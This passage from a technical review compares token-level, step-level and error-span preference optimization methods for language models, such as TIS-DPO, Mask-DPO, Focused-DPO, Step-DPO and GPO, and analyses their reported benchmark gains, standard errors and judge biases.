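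OTPO compares the two answers directly. It pairs tokens with similar embeddings using optimal transport, a method for finding the match between two collections with the smallest total distance, and derives token weights from the result. This should help most when the answers have much the same content in a different order. It should help less when the correct solution uses another method, because the faulty "30" then has no natural counterpart.

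The simplest weights depend only on position. D²PO weights the token at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that early tokens count most, on the assumption that early choices shape the rest of the answer. Liu and colleagues added a similar decay because their estimated weights tended to rise along long answers. They multiplied the weights by a factor that shrinks by 0.5% per token, and the share of safe replies rose from 96.7% to 97.9%.

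Such a scheme gives late errors less weight. At that rate, "30" at position 96 keeps 62% of its weight. If the weights are otherwise equal, its share of the push falls from 4.8% to 4.0%. By the two-thousandth token of a long reasoning chain, the weight is below 0.0001, so training would almost ignore an error there.

### Errors, style cues and noise

A token may get a high weight because it is an error, because it is merely typical of rejected answers, or because of noise in the estimate. Better benchmark scores don't show which, since a judge may also prefer the style that the weights reinforce.

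The best evidence that the estimated weights are not pure noise comes from Liu and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 which words made a reply harmless, then checked where those words ranked by estimated weight. When the weights came from the two DPO models, the words ranked on average at the 88th percentile of their reply. The average was the 78th percentile with the fine-tuned models and the 69th with the prompts, while random weights would give the 50th. The methods rank in the same order on safety, which suggests that better weights lead to better training.

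However, the sample answer that Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 includes the word "unethical", which signals the quality of a reply as much as it determines it. The distinction hardly matters in safety data, since a reply that calls a request unethical is usually a refusal, but it matters a great deal in arithmetic, where "30" can be wrong in one line and right in another.

The rise in TIS-DPO's weights with position also suggests that they reflect cues. The weights rose in both chosen and rejected answers, so the good and bad models' predictions must diverge further as an answer goes on. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models having more context at later positions. Halfway through a harmful reply, a model has enough context to identify what kind of reply it is and predict the rest accordingly. The weights of the later tokens then reflect that recognition, even if the decisive words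 came much earlier.

For Se-DPO, Zhao and colleagues compared the 20% of tokens with the highest learned weights early in training with the top 20% at the end. The overlap was 33.6%. Two random selections would overlap by 20%, so the early weights contained only a little information about the final ones. (In a separate run, the overlap for the raw size of the implicit reward was 56%.) The 33.6% overlap is equally consistent with importance changing as the model learns and with the early weights being mostly noise, and it doesn't show whether the final weights are right. To rule out noise at the end of training, the paper reports that high final weights had almost no correlation with how much a token's implicit reward varied over the last checkpoints.

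Stable weights can still reflect style cues. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues describe, high weights fell on variable names in code, character names in stories and sometimes line breaks in poems. These tokens plausibly signal content and structure, but none of them is an error. Chen and colleagues had found large implicit rewards on line breaks in a mathematics solution, where line breaks carry no such meaning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this kind of noise to early training, but the model that Chen and colleagues examined had finished its DPO training.

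Only T-REG has examples in which weights appear to track errors of fact. In the first, the right answer was "one dog", and the DPO model rewarded a different answer while the T-REG model marked it down. The models differed in the same way in the second, where the user wanted only the first letter of "Test" in capitals and the reply capitalised the whole word. In the third, the T-REG model rewarded a correct answer of 4 and the DPO model did not. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these are only illustrations, and say they know of no benchmark for token-level rewards.

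Replacing tokens, the idea behind cDPO, would be a more direct test. Researchers could take the tokens with the largest weights in a set of wrong solutions, swap each for an alternative to which the model gave a high probability, and sample completions. Replacing a token that caused the failure should raise the success rate, while replacing a style cue or a random token should not. The test suggested earlier for implicit rewards, which counts how often they point to the first error, would also work for token weights. ProcessBench already supplies solutions with that error marked.

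## Training on marked error spans

The weighted loss can also take its weights from existing marks. A person may have underlined the wrong words in an answer, a checker may have labelled each sentence true or false, or a failing test may have narrowed a bug down to a few lines. Each token's weight then depends on whether it lies inside a marked span.

The benefit of marking errors depends on how closely the marked span fits the error and how training treats the unmarked text. The table shows several kinds of mark applied to the 120-token modular arithmetic answer. It includes only the rejected answer and uses the earlier values of $1 - p$.

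| Marked text | Weight inside the mark | Weight outside | Share of the push on "30" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in DPO | – | 1 | 4.8% |
| Steps 4 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Step 4 | 1 | 0 | 19% |
| "30" | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| "30" | 1 | 0 | 100% |

### Corrected image descriptions

Models that describe pictures often mention things that aren't there. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct such hallucinations in about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model. The annotators rewrote only the wrong phrases, an average of 2.65 per answer of about 64 words. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. Each training pair used the corrected answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

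Their loss, dense DPO, replaces each answer's log-probability, under both the policy and the reference model, with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad N = n_u + \gamma\, n_c$$

Here $n_u$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens, and $\gamma$ is 5. As with SimPO's division by length, the terms for a shared opening cancel exactly only if $N$ is the same for both answers, so training on a correction that adds or removes words also slightly shifts the probability of the text before it.

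Human judges looked for hallucinations in the trained models' answers to 146 questions. Before preference training, Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of short questions about pictures, with answers written by people.

| Training | Answers with any hallucination | With a wrong position | With a wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 74.7% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
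| VQAv2, then DPO on the corrections | 57.5% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| VQAv2, then dense DPO | 55.5% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The extra weight made little difference. The two-point gap amounts to three answers out of 146, and dense DPO made more mistakes with numbers than ordinary DPO. The corrections themselves seem to have mattered more. A model trained on 200 of them hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. A corrected pair differs only where the first answer was wrong, while the answers in a ranked pair differ in wording, length and content at once.

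Yu and colleagues also applied their data and method to LLaVA, but the gain was smaller. The share of LLaVA's answers containing hallucinations fell by 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin after both stages of training. On a benchmark of general helpfulness, the Muffin-based model's conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its complex reasoning score fell from 97.7 to 91.6.

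### True and false sentences

A model can mark the errors in answers to factual questions. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write 32 answers to each of about 8,000 questions. A separate model, ANAH-v2, then judged every sentence. The answer with the largest share of acceptable sentences became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected answer. The procedure needs no new human labels, but ANAH-v2 has to check about 257,000 answers.

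Even the better answer usually contains some false sentences and the worse one some true ones. Mask-DPO leaves both out of the margin:

$$u_{\text{mask}} = \beta \sum_{\text{true sentences in } y_w} \rho_t(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\text{false sentences in } y_l} \rho_t(y_l)$$

If both answers open with the same true sentence, its contribution to the loss no longer cancels, because it counts only in the chosen answer, so training raises its probability. As with TIS-DPO, the signal for shared text doesn't come from the preference label, so any mistake by the checker directly affects training. Within a false sentence, the loss still doesn't distinguish a wrong date from the correct words around it.

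Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gives a clean comparison. The test had 177 questions on topics absent from training, and two systems scored the answers:

| Model | Correct, by ANAH-v2 | Correct, by FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask improved the score by 9.1 points when measured with ANAH-v2, but ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data. The improvement was 2.1 points when measured with FactScore, which checks individual facts and was not used in training. The mask probably helps, but by less than the 9.1-point improvement suggests.

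The model also became more accurate at writing biographies, which it had not trained on, with its FactScore rising from 30.3% to 39.4%. No ordinary DPO run on the same data was tested on biographies, so it isn't clear how much the mask contributed. More varied training topics helped. With the same number of pairs, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% on the main test, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics. Outside factual writing, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on GSM8K but fell by 5.0 on MATH, and both programming scores dropped slightly.

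Accurate error marks can't make up for badly constructed preference pairs. In one variant, Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, which should have made the chosen answers better. After training, the model scored 39.4%, well below its starting score. It wrote more than twice as many sentences as before, and most of them were false. It had apparently learned to write as if it had a reference document.

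### Faulty lines of code

Tests can show which of two versions of a program works, and comparing the versions then narrows down the fault. In *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model writes ten programs and a set of tests for each problem. The tests may also be wrong, so the method scores programs and tests together. A program's score rises when it passes high-scoring tests, and a test's score rises when high-scoring programs pass it. The method then uses the tests that the top-scoring program passes to decide which programs count as correct.

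The method pairs a correct program with a faulty one, strips off the opening and the ending that they share, and marks the middle. In one dataset the faulty middle averaged 43 tokens, or 28% of the program. With $\rho(\cdot)$ for the summed log-ratio of a passage, $m$ for a middle and $e_w$ for the ending of the chosen program, the margin is

$$u = \beta\,\big[\,2\rho(m_w) + \rho(e_w) - 2\rho(m_l)\,\big]$$

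The shared opening cancels, and the loss skips the ending of the rejected program, which is usually fine.

To check that the marks were in the right place, the researchers had the model complete programs from the end of the middle section. The completions passed 90% of the time after a correct middle section and 3% of the time after a faulty one. This is good evidence that the error is somewhere in the section's 43 tokens, though it doesn't show where.

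The results were sensitive to the size of the weight. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct solved 71.4% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, before training and 76.2% after training with a weight of 2 on the middle. With a weight of 5, it solved 68.8%. Putting the rejected ending back into the loss gave 74.9%.

*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs from debugging. GPT-4o writes a program and tests, then repairs the program for up to five rounds until it passes. The working version is the chosen answer, and an earlier version is the rejected one. A line-by-line comparison marks the lines that changed, and the loss covers the whole chosen program but only the changed lines of the rejected one. Building the pairs takes an estimated 10.4 model calls per task.

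Security flaws are often just as local. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure programs. Its method, localized preference optimization (LPO), applies SimPO's loss only to the tokens that differ within each pair and adds an imitation term for the rest of the secure program. The table compares all three methods with ordinary DPO on the same data. For StarCoder2, the "before" results are for the model already fine-tuned on the secure programs.

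| Method and model | Measure | Before | DPO | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused-DPO, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | Solved on LiveCodeBench | 31.2% | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| IterPref, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Average of nine scores | 45.5% | 45.5% | 48.8% |
| IterPref, CodeQwen1.5 7B | Average of nine scores | 49.3% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| LPO, StarCoder2 7B | Insecure programs (lower is better) | 31.6% | 31.8% | 11.4% |

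In every row, DPO left scores unchanged or lowered them, while using the error marks with the same data raised them. But when Wu and colleagues trained CodeQwen1.5 only to imitate the working programs, its average on four of the scores rose from 77.7% to 80.8%, compared with 82.2% for IterPref. Most of IterPref's improvement therefore came from good examples, and the marked errors added about 1.4 points. Imitation can't explain LPO's gain, because its model had already been trained that way. However, DPO and SimPO barely changed that model's scores, so their settings may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

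LPO also has the best evidence of transfer. After the researchers removed from the training data every type of weakness that appears in two of their benchmarks, StarCoder2 still wrote insecure programs only 16.6% of the time on the first. StarCoder2 kept its general coding ability, but not every model did. Mistral 7B solved 37.1% of the problems on one coding benchmark after imitation and 28.7% after LPO. Focused-DPO's headline result is a 43% relative gain on LiveCodeBench's hardest problems, which is a rise from 3.4% to 4.8%, or about four more problems out of 270.

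### The price of a mark

Marking error spans by hand may take little more time than ranking answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared two long answers. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds (9% more) when they also highlighted good and bad passages and gave reasons. They presumably spent most of the time reading, so the percentage increase could be larger for short answers that people can rank at a glance.

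A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave a new preference pair. In human evaluation, the model trained on these pairs reached an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the ranked pairs. Pairing each original answer directly with its final version gave 1612, which is not significantly lower. As in RLHF-V, having a corrected answer helped, and splitting the correction into small steps added little.

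The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but hardly ever on the exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so two people with different marks might each accept the other's. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that unmarked text may contain faults, and a loss that rewards all unmarked text will reward those faults too.

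Automatic marking takes little effort where tests or reference texts exist, but can be inaccurate elsewhere. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro marked errors in translations. Only 14% of the text it marked matched the marks of professional translators, and it found 29% of what they had marked. *SOPO* (2026) reports a span-level F1 of about 74 on a different task, marking unsupported claims in answers to questions. F-DPO, described in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), needs no marked spans. It uses only binary factuality labels to correct pairs in which the preference and the facts disagree.

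### Where a mark misses the fault

Error spans can't mark an omission, because the missing text isn't in the answer. If a program fails because it lacks a check for empty input, the repair only adds lines. The faulty version has no changed lines for IterPref to penalise, so IterPref can only raise the probability of the repaired program. Mask-DPO may even encourage omissions. It ranks answers by their share of true sentences, so an answer with two true sentences ranks above one with nine true sentences and one false one. In the biographies, the number of false facts per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, which may not be an improvement for a reader who wants a full account of someone's life.

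A marked token can also be the consequence of an earlier choice. Suppose a biography says "She won the prize in 1987" about someone who never won it. A checker might flag the year, but no year would have been right, because the mistake was starting the sentence. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues give an example within a single word, the mistranslation "disguise", which the model writes as "dis" followed by "guise", a sensible token after "dis".

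The span loss penalises a marked error span as a whole. If $P$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the loss is $-\log(1 - P)$, multiplied by the severity of the error. Suppose "dis" has a probability of 0.3 and "guise" 0.98. Penalising each token separately with $-\log(1 - p)$ pushes their logits down by 0.3 and 0.98, so "guise" gets the larger push even though the error was choosing "dis". With the span loss, the pushes are 0.29 and 0.008. The method locates the decision inside the span by pushing hardest on the token the model was least sure of, but it can't locate a decision made before the span began.

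After the first error in a translation, the method ignores correct text and trains only on any further errors. On English–German translation, ignoring that text improved the average error score from 3.33 to 2.94 (lower is better), while DPO trained on the same annotated translations scored 3.79. On Chinese–English, ignoring the text made no real difference.

Corrected answers also reintroduce the problem of near-identical pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on their single-edit pairs could make the model degenerate completely, so they used a different loss for those pairs. Restricting the loss to the words that differ does not solve the problem on its own. When Wu, Li and colleagues masked the unchanged lines in both programs, the model lost its basic ability to write code. LPO without its imitation term cut insecure programs further, to 8.0%, but the share of ordinary coding problems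 solved fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. A token with zero weight has no log-ratio in the loss, so the loss does not keep its probability close to the reference model's, and that probability can drift as the marked tokens change. Both methods work only when the loss also supports the correct text around the error.

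## What comparisons between the methods show

TDPO, Step-DPO and the token-weighting methods all beat DPO in the papers that introduced them. Those results are hard to compare, because each team chose its own models, data and tests, and teams tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Papers that use DPO and its successors as baselines for a newer method are more useful, because the team wants its own method to win but has little reason to favour one baseline over another.

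### Whole answers and tokens

Nguyen and colleagues made such a comparison in testing TBPO. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on chat preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with ranked answers, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. Five are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, and the sixth, GSM8K, consists of school-level maths word problems.

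| Method | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.59 | 18.49 | 63.82 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 34.87 | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 28.65 | 67.91 | 75.10 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 34.42 | 66.82 | 75.12 |

TDPO did worse than DPO on Mistral and better on Llama. The deficit on Mistral comes entirely from GSM8K, without which DPO averages 64.2 and TDPO 64.4. The 6-point gap on GSM8K is more than three standard errors, so the choice of test problems doesn't explain it, though an unlucky training run or a poorly chosen training setting might. On Llama, TDPO's lead comes mostly from the multiple-choice tests, such as TruthfulQA, where it scored 51.8 against DPO's 48.5. Its 0.9-point lead on GSM8K is small enough to be noise.

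TIS-DPO's average was 0.4 points above DPO's on Mistral and 0.6 points above on Llama. Each average has a standard error of about 0.45, so neither lead is strong evidence that TIS-DPO is better. The large gains reported in the TIS-DPO paper were in safety, which none of these six benchmarks measures.

These benchmarks are also a weak test of credit assignment. The usual software for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, so the model never writes an answer that could contain a wrong token. GSM8K requires a written solution, but the training data were general chat. DPO training on this data nearly doubled Mistral's GSM8K score, which suggests that the model improved more at setting out its solutions than at arithmetic.

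TDPO's original paper also claimed more varied output than DPO's. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by sampling five replies to each of 100 prompts, and found that the two methods' replies were similarly varied. Both methods produced less varied replies than the supervised model, with lower entropy and more shared wording between replies to the same prompt. TIS-DPO's replies were the least varied. The team says it used TDPO's published settings, so the different result may come from the data or the starting model.

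*TGDPO* compares DPO and TDPO on chat benchmarks. The table shows win rates for five training runs of each method. PairRM and ArmoRM are the reward models used to pick the training pairs, as in the Se-DPO tests. The runs in the last row started from a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

| Starting model and pairs | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | TDPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | TDPO | MT-Bench: DPO | TDPO |
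|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | 41.7 | 40.7 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 41.3 | 36.2 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 43.1 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned only, UltraFeedback | 9.9 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 15.7 |

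The two methods' scores never differ by more than 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. The gaps on MT-Bench are larger, but neither method consistently scores higher, and with 80 two-turn questions the standard error of each score is 3 to 4 points.

However, the settings partly explain this result. The team tuned DPO and its own method, but ran TDPO with DPO's tuned settings and a "KL-penalty scale" of 0.01. This scale is presumably TDPO2's constant $\alpha$, which Zeng and colleagues set to 0.5. At 0.01, the extra term has almost no effect. In the earlier example of the wrong "30", TDPO2's push on the token would be 0.897, against 0.90 for DPO. The table therefore shows that a very weak version of TDPO behaves like DPO, as expected.

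TDPO does better in a comparison that uses the published settings. Nguyen and colleagues had two judge models compare TBPO-Q with each baseline on MT-Bench. TBPO-Q's win rate was 73% and 77% against DPO, 70% and 72% against TIS-DPO, and 66% and 68% against TDPO. TDPO was therefore the hardest to beat, but with 160 comparisons per baseline, its advantage over DPO is between one and two standard errors. This fits the original finding that TDPO somewhat improves general chat quality, and it doesn't show how TDPO handles reasoning errors.

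### Whole answers and steps

*Full-Step-DPO* has the broadest comparison of DPO and Step-DPO outside Step-DPO's own paper. It covers four models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on mathematics:

| Starting model | MATH: before | DPO | Step-DPO | GSM8K: before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 |
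| DeepSeekMath 7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 |

Step-DPO looks far better than DPO here, but mainly because three of the DPO runs lowered accuracy. In Lai and colleagues' own test, DPO barely changed the MATH score of the same fine-tuned Qwen2 7B. In the new run, the score fell by 33.9 points (the paper's table gives 23.9, a subtraction error). A model that drops from 88% to 27% on school-level word problems has probably stopped producing usable solutions. This resembles the collapse that Dutulescu and colleagues observed when DPO lowered the probability of rejected tokens too far. The comparison shows that DPO can be fragile on mathematical data, but it doesn't measure how much comparing steps improves accuracy.

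The changes under Step-DPO are easier to interpret. The DeepSeekMath and Qwen2 rows are second evaluations of models that Lai and colleagues had already trained and released. These models gained 1.2 and 1.0 points on MATH, the same as in the original paper, although every score was about a point lower. The other two models were newly trained with the released code and data. One gained 0.7 points on MATH and the other lost 0.8, while both gained almost 2 points on GSM8K.

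Neither gain on GSM8K carried over to harder problems. The paper also tested all four models on 385 questions from China's 2023 university entrance examination and 272 undergraduate science problems. Step-DPO changed scores by between −3.7 and +1.1 points, with an average of −0.6. With so few problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the results show no clear sign of harm or benefit.

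Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO on MATH by 1.6 points on Mistral and 3.2 on Llama, but by only 0.3 on DeepSeekMath and 0.5 on Qwen2. The DeepSeekMath and Qwen2 baselines were trained for the original Step-DPO paper. The Mistral and Llama baselines were new runs and, unlike the originals, learned from mistakes and corrections that other models had written. This difference could explain part of Full-Step-DPO's advantage on those two models, so weighting every step may add little to a well-run Step-DPO.

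*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* proposes CU-DPO, which replaces the better-or-worse label with graded scores and first trains a model to choose an approach to each problem. Its baselines include DPO and Step-DPO on DeepMath and HARDMath2, two sets of difficult mathematics problems:

| Starting model | DeepMath: before | DPO | Step-DPO | HARDMath2: before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
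| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 64.2 | 65.3 | 66.8 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.5 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.1 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

Step-DPO leads DPO in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. These leads are about the same as in Lai and colleagues' own comparison, but they are weak evidence because each test set has only 150 problems, which makes the standard error of a score near 64% almost 4 points. The scores also don't fit the description of the test. If a model answers each of 150 problems once, its score must be a multiple of two thirds of a point, so it can't be 64.2%.

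The baseline also differs slightly from Step-DPO. A Math-Shepherd reward model, trained on the same 450 problems as everything else, labelled the first error instead of a person or GPT-4. Such labels often misplace the error, so the result compares DPO with a cheaper, noisier form of Step-DPO.

*GPO* offers a cleaner test, with pairs of solutions that diverge after a promising step. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasons at length, and both runs used the same DPO loss and the same settings:

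| Benchmark | Before | DPO | DPO with GPO's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 59.97 | 63.20 | 64.25 |
| MATH-500 | 71.60 | 82.40 | 86.80 |
| GSM8K | 86.50 | 86.05 | 88.48 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 54.09 | 57.08 | 58.93 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 38.80 | 48.28 | 51.93 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 26.67 |

GPO's pairs did better in all 35 comparisons, which covered seven benchmarks and five training methods, DPO and four others. On a set of long-context reasoning tasks, where the team grouped several steps into one to save computation, GPO reached 36.0%, 7 points above DPO. This is the strongest evidence here that it matters where two solutions diverge.

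The size of the benefit is less certain. The paper describes the scores as averages of three runs, but every MATH-500 and AIME score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. That is unlikely for averages, so some scores may come from single runs. If the DPO baseline used separately written solutions, as is usual, part of GPO's lead comes from the shared opening, which keeps correct early steps from being penalised no matter where the solutions diverge. The comparison with random restart points controls for this, and GPO's chosen steps still did better on both MATH and BIG-Bench Hard.

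### Choices that matter more than the unit of credit

Differences of one or two points between methods are small compared with the effects of ordinary training decisions. In *TGDPO*, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's win rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct by about 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4 on Arena-Hard. Nguyen and colleagues trained DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Using one value for all three can favour whichever method works best at that value, and a search over $\beta$ might have changed the order.

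The stopping point matters even more. The team behind *TGDPO* also trained three methods until their losses levelled off:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2: usual settings | Trained to convergence | Arena-Hard: usual settings | Trained to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.7 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 17.9 |
| SimPO | 39.8 | 4.6 | 28.7 | 2.4 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 | 43.9 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

After convergence, DPO was no better on AlpacaEval 2 than the starting model, which scored 30.6. TGDPO's lead over DPO on this benchmark is therefore either 2 points or 13, depending on when DPO training stopped. The larger figure is still informative, because a method that still performs well after long training doesn't require a search for the right stopping point. But it measures robustness to long training, and TGDPO's loss might level off early for reasons unrelated to which tokens get credit.

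The choice of whole-answer loss can also matter more than the unit of credit. In the experiments in *GPO*, ordinary DPO scored 82.4% on MATH-500 and KTO scored 77.2%. ORPO, which combines a preference term with imitation and needs no reference model, scored 75.2%, and SimPO scored 72.2%. The 10-point gap between DPO and SimPO is more than twice what DPO gained from GPO's pairs. On GSM8K, however, KTO scored highest at 89.3% and DPO lowest at 86.1%, slightly below the starting model.

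Even the order of two losses can change with the training setup. In *TGDPO*, SimPO scored 2 to 6 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four runs that began with an instruction-tuned model, but 6.5 points above it in the run that began with supervised fine-tuning only. The instruction-tuned models were also trained on their own answers, while the other model was trained on UltraFeedback's, so it is unclear whether the starting model or the training answers reversed the order.

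Label quality also affects the results. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of Llama 3 8B's training pairs, the average score of both versions of TBPO fell by 2.9 points, more than the 1.7-point gap between DPO and TDPO on the same model. A team might therefore gain more by spending its budget on cleaner labels than by changing the loss, at least when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

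The methods are also hard to compare because the finer-grained ones usually need more computation or labelling. TIS-DPO took three times as long as DPO in Nguyen and colleagues' setup, while Step-DPO needs extra labels and GPO extra rollouts. A fair test would give DPO equal resources for extra pairs, better labels or a wider search for settings. Most of these comparisons instead hold the number of training problems fixed, so they measure how much a method can extract from given problems when computation and labelling are unlimited.

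### Answer length and model judges

Judges, human or machine, often prefer longer answers, so a method can raise its win rate by making the model write more. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with a regression. They model the chance that A's answer beats B's as

$$\sigma\big(\Delta + \lambda \tanh(d/s) + b_x\big)$$

where $d$ is the difference in length, $s$ sets its scale, $b_x$ allows for the particular prompt $x$, and $\Delta$ is the advantage that remains after allowing for length. The length-corrected win rate is the prediction at $d = 0$. If two models are equally good, with $\Delta$ and $b_x$ both zero, but the length term is 0.4, A wins 60% of comparisons just by writing more. The correction brings this back to 50%. It can also remove too much, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it includes something the shorter one left out.

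Meng and colleagues found SimPO ahead of DPO using win rates corrected for output length, while *TGDPO* reports uncorrected win rates. This difference could explain part of their disagreement over SimPO, although Meng and colleagues found that SimPO and DPO produced outputs of about equal length.

The choice of judge can also change the order of the methods. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues had two language models compare each trained model's replies with the ones annotators had preferred in 200 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often the trained models won, without a correction for length:

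| Method | Judge: DeepSeek-V3 | Judge: Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| DPO | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| TDPO | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| TIS-DPO | 88.0% | 92.3% |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TDPO was the best of the four models, and all three preference methods improved on supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B instead ranked TIS-DPO first and placed both DPO and TDPO below supervised fine-tuning alone. The judges agreed on 90% of individual comparisons, but the trained models won so often that two judges with the same win rates would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. The test was also too easy to separate the models well, since every model beat the annotators' choice in at least 86% of dialogues.

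A judge that reads whole replies is poorly suited to comparing these methods. It may overlook one wrong number in a fluent solution, where the unit of credit should matter most, and react strongly to tone, where the unit should matter least. Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they score only the final answer and so miss errors that cancel out.

### How small the differences are

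The earlier noise estimate for Step-DPO's lead over DPO extends to other comparisons on checkable benchmarks. If the two models get different results on a fifth of the problems, the standard errors are:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO minus DPO, GSM8K, Mistral 7B | −6.2 | 1,319 | 1.2 |
| Full-Step-DPO minus Step-DPO, MATH, Qwen2 7B | +0.5 | 5,000 | 0.6 |
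| Step-DPO minus DPO, DeepMath, DeepSeek-R1 8B | +1.5 | 150 | 3.7 |
| GPO's pairs minus ordinary DPO, MATH-500 | +4.4 | 500 | 2.0 |
| GPO's pairs minus ordinary DPO, AIME 2024 | +6.7 | 30 | 8.2 |

Only TDPO's deficit on GSM8K and GPO's lead on MATH-500 are more than twice their standard error, and the GSM8K result favours the less fine-grained method. The calculation again leaves out variation between training runs, which few of these papers report.

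Step-DPO beat DPO on MATH in both of Lai and colleagues' comparisons, and the steps chosen by GPO helped on every benchmark. These results are weak individually, but together they make it fairly likely that, for mathematics, training on pairs that share a correct opening works better than training on pairs of separately written answers, by perhaps one to four points. The evidence for token-level losses is weaker, because TDPO and TIS-DPO have not consistently outperformed DPO outside the papers that introduced them.

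A better experiment would use the same preference pairs throughout and change only the loss. One could take solutions that share an opening, train one model on the full continuations, another on the first differing step and a third with token weights, and tune each equally thoroughly. Three to five runs per method and several thousand test problems would be enough to detect a one-point difference. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions.

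### What developers use

Whole-answer methods such as DPO remain common for chat, according to Lambert's textbook. This fits the comparisons, since tone and helpfulness depend on the whole reply and the finer-grained methods offer no reliable gain there. Most of the runs above used small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of whether a frontier developer would benefit from switching to the finer-grained methods.

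For reasoning, many developers have moved from fixed preference pairs to online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new solutions throughout training. *GPO* notes the wide use of PPO and GRPO for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Online training has two advantages over preference pairs: the model always learns from its own current mistakes, and a checker marks each solution right or wrong without a human judge. But the verdict still covers the whole solution, so credit assignment is still a problem.

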